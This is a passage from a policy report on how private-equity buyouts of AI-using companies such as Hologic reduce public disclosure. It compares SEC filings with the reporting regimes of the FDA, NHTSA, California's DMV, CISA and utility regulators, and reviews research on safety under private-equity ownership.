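| Funds | Blackstone Capital Partners IX, TPG Partners IX and others | Whatever the manager has | Total assets, auditor and number of investors |
| Holding companies | Hopper Parent and any intermediate entities | Accounts and debts of the whole group | Little more than a name and place of incorporation |
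| Lenders | Banks and credit funds | Regular accounts, in confidence | Loan terms that reach the press |
| AI operator | Hologic | Its own faults and incidents | Regulators' records and whatever it chooses to publish |

Even people whose pensions are invested in private-equity funds get little information about the companies those funds own. California makes its public pension funds publish the fees they pay to private-equity managers, but lets them withhold records about the companies those managers invest in. A retired teacher could learn from the pension fund that a private-equity fund had returned 12% a year, but not whether one of its companies had recalled a product.

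Some information still becomes public because Blackstone and TPG are themselves listed, but their 10-Ks have to cover only what is material to the two firms. The Hologic deal would be about 1.4% of the $1.3 trillion Blackstone manages, even if Blackstone had paid for all of it.

A better source may be the funds that managers now sell to wealthy individuals. TPG Private Equity Opportunities, one of the buyers named in the proxy statement, is such a fund, and Octus' *Blackstone and TPG Secure $12.25B in Debt Commitments for Hologic Acquisition* (2025) reported that Blackstone expected its own fund for individuals to take part. These funds usually have enough investors to fall under Section 12(g), so they file 10-Ks. If a fund's stake in Hologic is large enough to list separately, the 10-K will include its estimated value. A sudden drop would show that something had gone wrong, but not whether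 the cause was a faulty product or a rise in interest rates.

Private owners can also break up a company without explaining why. In July 2026 Blackstone and TPG were considering selling Hologic's surgical business, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *TPG and Blackstone Reportedly Explore Sale of Hologic Surgical Unit* (2026). A listed company can also keep such plans private, but it would report a material sale in an 8-K and in its next accounts. Hologic's owners could sell the unit to another private buyer and never publish the price.

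A public register of owners would help, but the United States doesn't have one. In 2021 Congress voted to make companies report their real owners to the Treasury, for use only by the authorities. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

### What managers tell the SEC

Large private-equity managers must register with the SEC and file Form ADV, which anyone can read online. It covers the manager's owners, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary record, and gives some basic facts about each fund. Managers don't have to list the companies each fund owns on the form. A reader could find the auditor and total assets of Blackstone Capital Partners IX there, but not learn that the fund had bought part of a company that makes cancer-detection software.

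Form PF requires more information, but the filings are confidential. Congress provided for the form in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 so that regulators could watch for threats to the financial system and protect investors. Managers with at least $2 billion in private-equity funds must include figures on borrowing by the companies they control. The form has no questions about recalls, accidents or AI. If SEC staff learned from a filing that a maker of diagnostic tools was close to default, they could not normally warn hospitals.

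Regulators themselves may soon receive less information about private funds. In April 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, proposed raising the threshold for filing Form PF from $150 million in private funds to $1 billion, according to Paul Weiss' *SEC and CFTC Jointly Propose Amendments to Form PF* (2026). Almost half of the managers who now file would no longer have to, according to *SEC and CFTC Jointly Propose Amendments to Reduce Private Fund Reporting Burdens*.

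Private-equity managers must also report certain events each quarter, such as investors removing a fund's general partner. The proposal would end those reports, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Form PF Amendments Signal Slimmer Private Fund Reporting*. It would not change the threshold for large private-equity managers, as Mondaq points out, so Blackstone and TPG would still file the longer version. The CFTC and SEC were still considering comments at the end of August. Their *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) also delayed an expansion of the form, adopted in 2024, until 1 July 2027.

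In August 2023 the SEC adopted rules that would have required private-fund managers to send investors a quarterly statement of the fund's fees and performance, including any money that the fund's companies paid to the manager. The rules would also have required a yearly audit of each fund and limited special deals for favoured investors. In June 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out all of the rules. It held that one of the powers the SEC relied on applied only to retail customers, and that the agency had not shown how the rules would prevent fraud.

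These rules would have informed fund investors but not the public. Suppose a company that makes diagnostic software paid its owners $30 million a year in "monitoring fees" while cutting its testing team. A pension fund invested with those owners would have seen the fees in its quarterly statement. The hospitals that used the software would not have seen the statement, which would not have mentioned the testing cuts anyway.

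### Debt without public accounts

The buyers of Hologic arranged $12.25 billion of debt, which Octus breaks down into $9.5 billion of first-lien term loans, $2 billion of second-lien term loans and a $750 million credit line that works like an overdraft. If Hologic failed, the first-lien lenders would have the first claim on its assets, so the second-lien lenders charge more. Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the arranging banks, gives the same figures in *Blackstone and TPG $12.25 billion Hologic acquisition financing*.

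The proxy statement confirms the types of loan and puts the deal's total cost at about $17.9 billion, but its section on the debt omits the size of each loan. If the buyers drew both sets of term loans in full, they borrowed about 64% of the cost. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, TPG Deliver $7 Billion Test to Risky Loan Market* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the whole debt package was seven times Hologic's yearly earnings. In 2013, American bank regulators warned that debt above six times earnings was a concern in most industries.

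None of this borrowing requires Hologic to publish accounts, because all of it is loans. Registered bonds would have required it to, as they did at HCA, because bonds are securities. Courts have not treated loans as securities, even when banks split them up and sell the pieces to dozens of investment funds.

The leading case involves Millennium, an American drug-testing laboratory that borrowed about $1.8 billion in this way in 2014. The next year it agreed to pay $256 million to settle federal claims, mainly over unnecessary tests, and went bankrupt. A trustee sued the banks, alleging that they had misled the lenders about the government's investigation. If so, even professional lenders with access to private information had missed a crucial fact about the company. In 2023 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the loans were not securities, so the trustee could not use securities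 law.

Lenders could insist on public reports, but they had little reason to ask Hologic for them. Bloomberg's *Hologic’s $8.75 Billion of Buyout Loans See Strong Demand* (2026) reports that demand was so strong that the banks cut the interest rate. Private Equity Wire's *PSP, Oaktree and other direct lenders buy Hologic debt* lists Oaktree, Franklin Templeton and Blackstone's own credit business among the buyers of the second-lien debt. Blackstone is therefore both an owner of Hologic and a lender to it. If a mutual fund ends up holding any of the debt, the fund's published valuation may give outsiders a rough warning of financial trouble, as Fidelity's did at X.

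The cost of the debt matters for safety because a company can't spend the same money on interest and on other things. The second-lien loans carry an interest rate five percentage points above a benchmark. With the benchmark at 4%, Hologic would pay 9% on $2 billion, or $180 million a year. At the end of 2025 it was spending $96 million a year on research for its whole breast-health business. The public can no longer check whether Hologic can afford both, though it may well be able to.

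### Rules that look through to the owner

Britain has tried to make private-equity owners more open through voluntary disclosure guidelines, which the banker David Walker wrote in 2007 after a run of big buyouts caused a political row. Under the guidelines, a large British company owned by private equity should publish an annual report, much like a listed company's, within six months of its year-end. The report should say which fund owns the company, who sits on the board and what the main risks are. The company should also publish a shorter update mid-year.

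The guidelines are still voluntary. A monitoring group reviews a selection of reports each year and says which companies fall short, but it can't fine anyone. British law already makes private companies file accounts, so the guidelines add the most information about ownership. A diagnostic-software company with 200 employees would probably be too small for the guidelines to cover.

Congress voted in 2010 to make American nursing homes reveal more about their owners, but the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much of the homes' care, did not issue the detailed rule until November 2023. The rule requires each home to name the people and companies that own it, manage it, control its finances or lease it the building, and to state whether any of them is a private-equity company. CMS later moved the deadline for existing homes from May 2025 to August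 2025, and then to January 2026. CMS also has an older public database of nursing-home owners, which does not depend on that deadline.

Owners can take money out of nursing homes through the landlords and management companies they also own. Illinois requires nursing homes to report what they pay to related companies. *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care* (2024), by Ashvin Gandhi and Andrew Olenski, used these reports to estimate that 63% of the homes' profits in 2019 were hidden in inflated rents and fees paid to businesses with the same owners. A home that told its regulator it could not afford more nurses might therefore have had the money. The study covered homes with all kinds of owners, not only private-equity funds.

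Naming the owner lets outsiders connect faults that would otherwise look unrelated, though it doesn't reveal any faults by itself. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services publishes inspection results for every nursing home, so a researcher who knows the owners can check whether one fund's homes are getting worse. For AI tools, the equivalent would be a product database that listed the fund that owns each manufacturer.

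### Patients

The best-known study of deaths under private-equity owners is *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024), on American nursing homes. The homes took healthier patients after a buyout, so simply comparing death rates would have been misleading. The researchers instead used patients' distance from the homes, because people tend to choose a home near where they live, and whether the nearest one belongs to a private-equity fund should have little to do with how ill they are.

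For short-stay Medicare patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance, going to one owned by a private-equity firm raised the risk of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by about 11%. If 150 of 1,000 such patients would have died in that period after going to other homes, this increase would mean about 17 more deaths. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. A 2021 draft of the study estimated about 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years.

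*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private-equity firms with 259 similar hospitals that were not. It used Medicare claims from up to three years before and after each purchase. Harm to patients in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25% at the acquired hospitals relative to the other hospitals. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, rose by 38% even though the acquired hospitals placed 16% fewer central lines.

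The increase was small in absolute terms, at 4.6 more cases per 10,000 hospital stays. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. The hospitals were treating somewhat younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, which probably explains the fall.

A later study, *Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan et al., 2025), found that after private-equity firms bought hospitals, deaths in their emergency departments rose by 7 per 10,000 visits, or about 13%, relative to similar hospitals. Spending on salaries fell by 18% in those departments and by 16% in intensive care. This makes reduced staffing a plausible cause of the additional deaths, though the study could not prove it.

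Other researchers have found no harm, or even a benefit. Cerullo and colleagues (2022) found that the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days fell by about 1.4 percentage points more at hospitals that private-equity firms had bought than at others. They found no significant difference for the other conditions they studied, which included strokes and pneumonia. In *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry* (2025), Janet Gao, Yongseok Kim and Merih Sevilir found that death rates were no worse under private-equity buyers than under other companies that bought hospitals.

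### Workers, diners and pollution

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021), the study most relevant to take-privates, found that workplaces of listed American companies became safer after private-equity firms bought them. Compared with similar workplaces elsewhere, yearly injuries fell by between 0.74 and 1 per 100 workers, or 11% to 15% of the earlier rate, and the decline lasted. One possible explanation in the paper is that managers no longer had to please the stock market every quarter.

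In the mine study, injuries fell by 13% after owners had to include safety records in their SEC filings. In the buyout study, they fell by about the same amount in companies that were leaving the SEC's reporting system. The two results are compatible because filings can improve safety while something else about a buyout improves it more. But a company's safety record doesn't necessarily get worse when it stops filing.

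In *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (2016), Shai Bernstein and Albert Sheen found that restaurants also became cleaner and safer after buyouts. They used Florida's health-inspection records to study 103 buyouts of restaurant chains. The new owners probably caused the improvement, because it was larger in restaurants that the chain ran itself than in franchises with the same name and menu, where the owners had less control.

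The results on pollution depend on the type of private company. Shive and Forster (2020), in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, examined American greenhouse-gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. After allowing for industry, location and size, they found that independent private companies polluted less than listed ones and that the Environmental Protection Agency was less likely to fine them. They found no difference between companies backed by private-equity firms and listed ones.

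### Why the results differ

The safety record under private-equity owners depends heavily on who pays for the harm. Worker injuries raise an employer's insurance premiums, so an owner who prevents them saves money. Medicare pays a nursing home by the day, and the home loses little if a patient dies a month after leaving. Aymen Bellon found the same pattern among oil and gas companies in *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* (2020). Private-equity owners cut the use of toxic chemicals sharply on average, but pollution rose in places where the companies were unlikely to be held liable for it.

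Customers also need to be able to see the danger. A diner can notice that a restaurant is dirty, and the state publishes its inspection results. A frail patient has only a few days to choose a nursing home and may never be well enough to move. Scan-reading software seems more like the nursing home, because a woman whose cancer it missed will probably not know for months and may blame the radiologist. A driverless taxi is closer to the restaurant, because bystanders can see it crash.

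Debt seems to make companies less safe, at least for their workers. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw found that injury rates rose when companies had more debt and when their cash ran short. Yet injuries fell after listed companies were bought out, even though buyouts normally add a lot of debt. Better management or longer-term planning must have outweighed the effect of the debt in those cases, but might not at a company whose sales were falling.

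Debt also leaves the owners with less to lose in a disaster. Suppose a company is worth $18 billion and has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would ruin it. Without debt, the shareholders' expected loss is $180 million a year, so they would gain by spending $100 million a year on a safeguard that removes the risk. If the company owes $12 billion, the owners have only $6 billion at stake and an expected loss of $60 million a year. The safeguard would then cost them more than it saves them, though it is worth just as much to everyone else. The lenders could insist on it, but only if they knew about the danger.

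Privately held companies have very different kinds of owners. The independent companies in Shive and Forster's study had no fund that needed to sell them within five years. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, which has venture investors and no buyout debt, so studies of owners like Hologic's provide little evidence about it.

### The defenders' best reply

Defenders of private equity can argue that a fund has stronger reasons to care about safety than scattered shareholders do. It can see any of the company's records and replace a careless chief executive within a day. It also has to sell the company in a few years to a buyer whose lawyers and engineers will review the company's incident reports, so a hidden fault could cost the fund billions. On this view, health care is unusual because the government pays for care without paying enough for quality, while the restaurants and factories show how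 the same owners behave when safety is profitable.

Defenders of private equity can add that critics often compare a buyout with the wrong alternative. Some of the hospitals that were bought out might otherwise have closed, or gone to another chain that would have cut just as many jobs. Gao, Kim and Sevilir's comparison with other buyers supports this.

The reply is strong for faults that a careful buyer would find. It is weaker for slow harm, such as cancers discovered after the sale, and for accidents too big for the owners to pay for. It also doesn't help outsiders who need to judge the company today, because the next buyer sees the incident reports in confidence.

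Too few AI operators have been bought out for a study like these, but PowerSchool, an American company whose software stores school records, gives some idea of how an incident becomes public. The private-equity firm Bain Capital took it private in October 2024. On 28 December the company discovered that hackers had copied the records of students and teachers, and it told schools on 7 January. The hackers had got into its systems before the sale closed, so the breach isn't good evidence about Bain's approach to security. But PowerSchool no longer had to file an 8-K, and it declined to tell reporters how many people were affected. Federal prosecutors gave an official figure of about 60 million students and 10 million teachers in May 2025, when they charged a 19-year-old student.

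## What sector regulators publish about AI in medicine, transport and infrastructure

Sector regulators oversee companies that make medical devices, run driverless taxis or supply electricity, and continue to do so after a change of owner. How far a regulator's publications can replace a 10-K depends on whether the rules apply equally to private companies, what companies must report, whether the public sees the reports, and whether they cover the company as well as its product.

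American safety rules rarely exempt privately owned companies. Regulators publish information less consistently, because companies can ask them to keep parts of their reports secret. They publish the least information about the companies themselves.

### Medical devices

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows the FDA that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA publishes its decision and usually a summary from the maker that describes the device and its tests. It also keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, which had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025. The FDA compiles the list mostly from these summaries, so the list can miss a device whose summary doesn't mention AI.

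An FDA clearance summary can be far more useful to a hospital than a 10-K, because it may give the number of scans in a test and the share of cancers the software found. But *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed the public documents for 130 AI devices and found that the makers of 59 left out the number of patients or scans in the test. A summary also describes the device as it was when the FDA cleared it, so readers need other sources for later problems.

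A maker that repairs or withdraws a medical device to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within ten working days, and the FDA posts the product's name and the reason in its public recall database. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the FDA's authorisation. Publicly traded companies made roughly half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls.

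That doesn't prove that private makers are safer. Listed companies tend to be bigger and sell more devices, so more doctors can notice a fault. Investors may also push listed companies to launch too early. The comparison was possible only because the FDA publishes recalls for both groups.

The FDA's adverse-event database, MAUDE, covers individual injuries and malfunctions. Makers must report when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can choose whether to report. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), the public can see the names of the device and its maker, the type of event, and short accounts of what happened and how the maker responded.

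Many events never reach the database, so nobody can use it to work out how common a fault is, according to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* (2021). The database is also poorly suited to finding AI faults. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorted the reports using international codes with 27 main categories of device problem. One category covers software and groups AI systems with ordinary programs.

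*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined the reports on AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2010 through 2023. Some columns in the report database were empty, and the information in others was often "inaccurate, vague, or misleading". The reports contained nothing about the data makers used to train and test their models, so a hospital with many elderly patients could not learn from the reports whether a maker had tested its tool mainly on younger people.

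Better forms would not solve the whole problem, because many AI errors don't look like reportable events. Suppose scan-reading software examines 1,000 women with breast cancer each year and misses 100 of them. After an update, it misses 150. The 50 additional misses look just like the other 100, and a radiologist also looked at every scan. A hospital with 40 such patients a year would expect four misses and get six, which could easily be chance. Nobody would have a clear reason to file a report, even though the update had made the software 50% more likely to miss a cancer.

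Someone could find this fault by pooling results from many hospitals, but the FDA doesn't generally require makers of cleared devices to publish their error rates after release. It doesn't ask for their financial accounts either, so its databases can't replace the information about debts and suppliers that Hologic disclosed in its 10-Ks.

### Epic's sepsis predictor

Some medical AI has avoided FDA review. Epic, a private company, makes the patient-records software used by many large American hospitals. It also supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic developed the model using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and did not put it through FDA clearance. A 2016 law exempts some software from FDA review if it advises doctors and they can examine the reasons for its advice.

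Epic gave hospitals its own accuracy figures for its sepsis prediction model, but outsiders knew little about how the model worked. The first large independent test came from the University of Michigan, whose hospital was an Epic customer and had the records to check the predictions. The resulting paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021), compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays.

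Researchers in Michigan measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. On this measure, a perfect model would get 1 and random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the hospital's usual alert level, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it set off alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't allowed for the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model.

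A stock-market listing would probably not have made these figures public sooner, since 10-Ks seldom give a product's error rate. FDA clearance might have, because Epic would have had to submit test results before selling the model. Instead, the public depended on a customer that had enough data and expertise to test the model itself and was willing to publish the result.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis predictor in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. That September, the FDA said in guidance that software warning doctors about a condition as urgent as sepsis is a medical device. In 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from Prenosis, another private company. But guidance isn't binding, and hospitals kept using sepsis predictors that the FDA had not cleared. The FDA relaxed parts of the guidance in January 2026.

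Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified health-record software, whoever owns them, to tell hospitals that use their predictive tools how they trained the tools and whether anyone has tested them on outside data. This information would have helped Epic's customers in 2021. The rule doesn't require developers to tell patients or the press, and in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement.

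Outside researchers are still the public's best source of information. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) retested Epic's original model. It scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seemed to be detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. A single accuracy figure could have hidden this, even if a regulator had reported it honestly.

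### Federal crash reports

Incident reporting suits driverless vehicles better than medical AI because a car crash is much easier to notice than a missed diagnosis. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, or with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human stays responsible. The order applies to both listed and private companies.

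The order's third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the amendment kept the order's basic structure but eased some duties. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes and can report lesser ones monthly. For driver-assistance systems, they no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, they must still report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

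NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, publishes data every month on crashes involving vehicles with automated systems. A reader can see which company reported a crash, where it happened, how fast the vehicle was going and how badly anyone was hurt. But companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that the written accounts can help explain how a crash occurred.

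Companies can withhold the crash report details that a reader would most want in order to find a known weakness. If a private operator reports 40 crashes, and 30 of them involved the same software release in heavy rain, NHTSA can see the pattern and demand a recall, but a city deciding whether to let the company run taxis sees only 40 crashes. Being publicly listed doesn't determine what a company discloses. In 2025 Tesla, which is listed, withheld its accounts of robotaxi crashes, while Alphabet's Waymo published its own.

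The data reported under the order also doesn't show crash rates, because companies don't have to report how far they drove. A company with 50 crashes in ten million miles has a much lower crash rate than one with 20 crashes in a million, but looks worse in the data. NHTSA also warns that some totals count the same crash more than once, because several companies may report it.

In May 2026 NHTSA asked to keep collecting incident reports for another three years. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, the agency estimated that each report takes about two hours to prepare and that companies would spend 19,208 hours a year on them, down from 31,319 under the earlier version of the requirement. At the hourly wage NHTSA used, that comes to about $2.4 million a year for the whole industry. Listed companies spend $2.7 billion on their annual disclosures, though these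 cover much more than incident reports do.

The information regulators publish depends on companies reporting honestly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, an unlisted company majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. It later paid NHTSA $1.5 million and admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. Cruise may have hidden the facts for much the same reason a listed company would, since bad news could lose it permits as well as investors.

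### California's permits

California requires companies to have a permit to test driverless vehicles on its roads, and this gives the public more information than the federal order does. Companies must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and the DMV posts the reports online. From 2015 it also published yearly figures on each company's test mileage and disengagements, which are the times a human driver or the system itself switched the automation off.

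Disengagements were a poor measure of safety because a company could improve its figure by testing on empty roads or telling its drivers to intervene less often. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement counts with reports on specific failures, such as a vehicle becoming immobilized in traffic.

Pony.ai is an example of how much a reader could learn from regulators about a private operator. In October 2021, three years before the company listed its shares, one of its cars turned right in Fremont, crossed the centre of the road and hit a sign. The DMV posted the collision report and then suspended the company's permit for driverless testing. NHTSA began asking questions, and the following March Pony.ai recalled the three cars that had the faulty software. According to the recall notice, a diagnostic check could wrongly indicate that the car had lost track of its position, which shut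 down the automated system.

The public learned what happened in this crash, what caused it and what the remedy was. Pony.ai would not have had to describe any of this so precisely in a 10-K. But the public did not learn how many engineers worked on testing at Pony.ai, who had approved the software or how long the company's money would last. California asks for one piece of financial information, proof that the company can pay $5 million in damages. That amount might cover one serious accident, but the proof shows very little about whether the company can afford to maintain its cars.

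### Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act for power, water and other essential services. It covers 16 sectors, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*. Companies will have to report a serious attack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and any ransom payment within 24 hours. In 2024 CISA estimated that its draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, whether or not they are listed on a stock exchange.

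CIRCIA's incident-reporting duty is not yet in force because CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent a draft to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still pending in November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that CISA has not released the draft of its cyber incident reporting rule, so outsiders don't know which companies it covers. Industry has asked for a narrower rule, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie expected the meetings CISA held in June to influence the result (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes one complaint, that a utility may have to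 report the same attack to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

The public will see very little of what companies report. The 2022 law exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and stops regulators from using them to punish the company. CISA must publish quarterly findings, but only in anonymised form. Mascellino adds that organisations that report voluntarily today can also have their information protected from disclosure.

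There are good reasons to protect these reports. A utility that has just found hackers in its control system needs help quickly, and it may hesitate to call CISA if the call could lead to a fine. Details of an unrepaired weakness would also help other attackers. But the secrecy makes the law a poor substitute for the 8-K, in which a listed utility has to tell the public about a material attack within days. After a take-private, the utility would have to tell CISA, probably sooner, but might never tell its customers.

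Electricity regulators have become more secretive too. Until 2020 the public could read about utilities' violations of cybersecurity standards, usually without the utility's name. Since then the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the body that writes the standards have kept these case files entirely confidential.

Cyber reports would also miss most failures of AI itself. The 2022 law concerns unauthorized interference with computer systems, so it would not apply if a utility's own forecasting model badly underestimated demand and left a city without power. The Department of Energy publishes a list of large power cuts, with the area and number of customers affected, but readers could not tell from it that a model had caused an outage.

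### The sale of ALLETE

State regulators usually have to approve the sale of an electric utility, so they can make the buyer promise to keep publishing information. They had to consider this when ALLETE, the listed owner of Minnesota Power, agreed to be taken private in a deal worth more than $6 billion. The buyers were CPP Investments, which manages Canadian pension money, and Global Infrastructure Partners, which BlackRock owns.

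In July 2025 Megan McKenzie, the state judge who heard the evidence, recommended rejecting the sale, partly because the public would lose information. *In the Matter of the Petition of Minnesota Power* (Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings, 2025) contains an unusually careful comparison of SEC filings with those of a sector regulator.

McKenzie found that a lot of information would remain available under private ownership. ALLETE would still send FERC detailed annual and quarterly reports on its power plants, building work and operating costs, and file yearly reports with the state on its ownership and financing. But the FERC forms cover only the regulated utility, while the 10-K also covered ALLETE's other businesses, its risk factors and management's account of its strategy. The state reports come much less often. Minnesota law does not otherwise require a utility to file public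 accounts.

Minnesota's Public Utilities Commission stood to lose information, because the parties in its hearings used ALLETE's SEC filings to judge the whole group's finances. McKenzie concluded that the sale would "significantly reduce information about ALLETE" available to the commission and to customers. The Minnesota Office of the Attorney General's *Initial Brief* (2025) added that analysts at several big banks, who regularly studied the company at the time, would probably stop doing so.

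The buyers, CPP Investments and GIP, offered to file audited accounts every year for ALLETE and the holding company directly above it, but not for themselves. They also offered to give the regulator access to the holding company's books and to keep publishing a sustainability report. The missing accounts mattered because an owner's debts can bankrupt a utility. McKenzie cited the Texas power company TXU, which private-equity funds bought in 2007 and later went bankrupt because its revenue couldn't cover its debts.

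The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission unanimously approved the sale of Allete on 3 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Wins Approval of $6 Billion Allete Deal* (2025). The commission lists "expanded reporting and transparency" among its conditions, along with a board that has a majority of independent directors. The buyers had first offered three independent seats out of thirteen. The board requirement gave the commission more control over the board than SEC filings could have.

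But the conditions did not keep ALLETE reporting to the SEC. ALLETE (2025) expected the sale to close on 15 December, and the company then filed Form 15 to end its reporting. On the form, ALLETE listed no other securities that required it to keep reporting. A utility company that goes private can remain in the reporting system when investors hold its bonds. Puget Energy, which owns the largest utility in Washington state, went private in 2009 and still files annual reports (10-Ks).

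Utility regulation also gives the public a rare view of spending on upkeep, because a utility that wants to charge more has to justify its costs in a public case. An infrastructure fund bought Upper Peninsula Power, a small Michigan utility, in 2014. In its case the next year, McKenzie notes, the company revealed that it had cut maintenance of its power lines during the sale. It then asked customers to pay for a large increase in maintenance. AI operators face no comparable proceeding in which they must explain cuts to their testing budgets.

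### Trade secrets

McKenzie's published report has blanks in place of some of the most useful facts. It shows that the buyers expected ALLETE to raise its prices faster than inflation, but not how much faster, what return the buyers were aiming for, or how long GIP planned to hold its investment. McKenzie and the parties' representatives had seen these figures under an order to keep them secret.

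According to the Minnesota Office of the Attorney General, the buyers blacked out passages in documents that the public was never going to see. Another state department needed several months and a judge's order to get some of those passages restored. A regulator may therefore know less than its legal powers suggest, and the public may know even less.

Minnesota has its own law on trade secrets, but federal agencies are covered by the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which lets anyone ask for government records. Its fourth exemption allows an agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it got from someone else. Another federal law makes it a crime for officials to release trade secrets without authority, so an agency that is unsure has good reason to withhold the information.

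The exemption used to be narrower. For decades, when a company was required to submit information, most courts let the agency keep it confidential only if publication was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to get. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for the amount each store took in food stamps. The Court ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

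If a private robotaxi company reports a software fault to a regulator that has promised confidentiality, the company now mainly has to show that it doesn't publish such information. Under the old test, it would have had to explain how competitors could use the report against it. The exemption doesn't require courts to weigh the company's interest against the safety of pedestrians. In 2016 Congress required agencies to foresee some harm before withholding a record, but courts disagree about how much this adds.

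When a company goes private, the exemption for confidential information can cover more of what it gives regulators. A company can't claim a fact is confidential after publishing it in its 10-K. Once it stops filing 10-Ks, it can keep new facts of the same kind confidential, such as the name of its only supplier, and a regulator that receives them may have to withhold them too. The loss of SEC filings could therefore also reduce what other agencies release.

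States have similar disputes. In 2022 Waymo sued California's DMV to stop it from releasing parts of a permit application to someone who had requested it. Those parts covered how its cars handled difficult situations, when they called on a human for help and how the company analysed crashes. Waymo said competitors could exploit the information, and the court let the company keep it secret. Disclosure might well have helped competitors, but it would also have helped anyone who wanted to know how safe the cars were.

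Aviation combines secrecy and publication better than NHTSA's crash reporting does. Pilots and air-traffic controllers report near misses in confidence to a programme run by NASA, which removes the names and publishes the accounts. Researchers can then learn how accidents nearly happen, and the people who report them don't fear punishment. NHTSA's crash data can name the company but omit the account of what happened. There are so few robotaxi companies that hiding the name would be hard, but an account of what the software did wrong would be more useful to other operators than the name is.

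### The regimes compared

| Regime | Applies equally to private companies? | What companies must report | What the public sees | Does it cover the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Yes | Tests before sale, serious injuries, dangerous malfunctions, recalls | Most of it, though summaries and injury reports are often incomplete | No, apart from inspections and warning letters |
| Rule on health-record software | Yes | How the developer trained and tested a predictive tool | Nothing; the information goes to hospitals | No |
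| Federal crash order | Yes | Certain crashes, within five days or monthly | Monthly data; companies may withhold the software version, operating conditions and written account | No |
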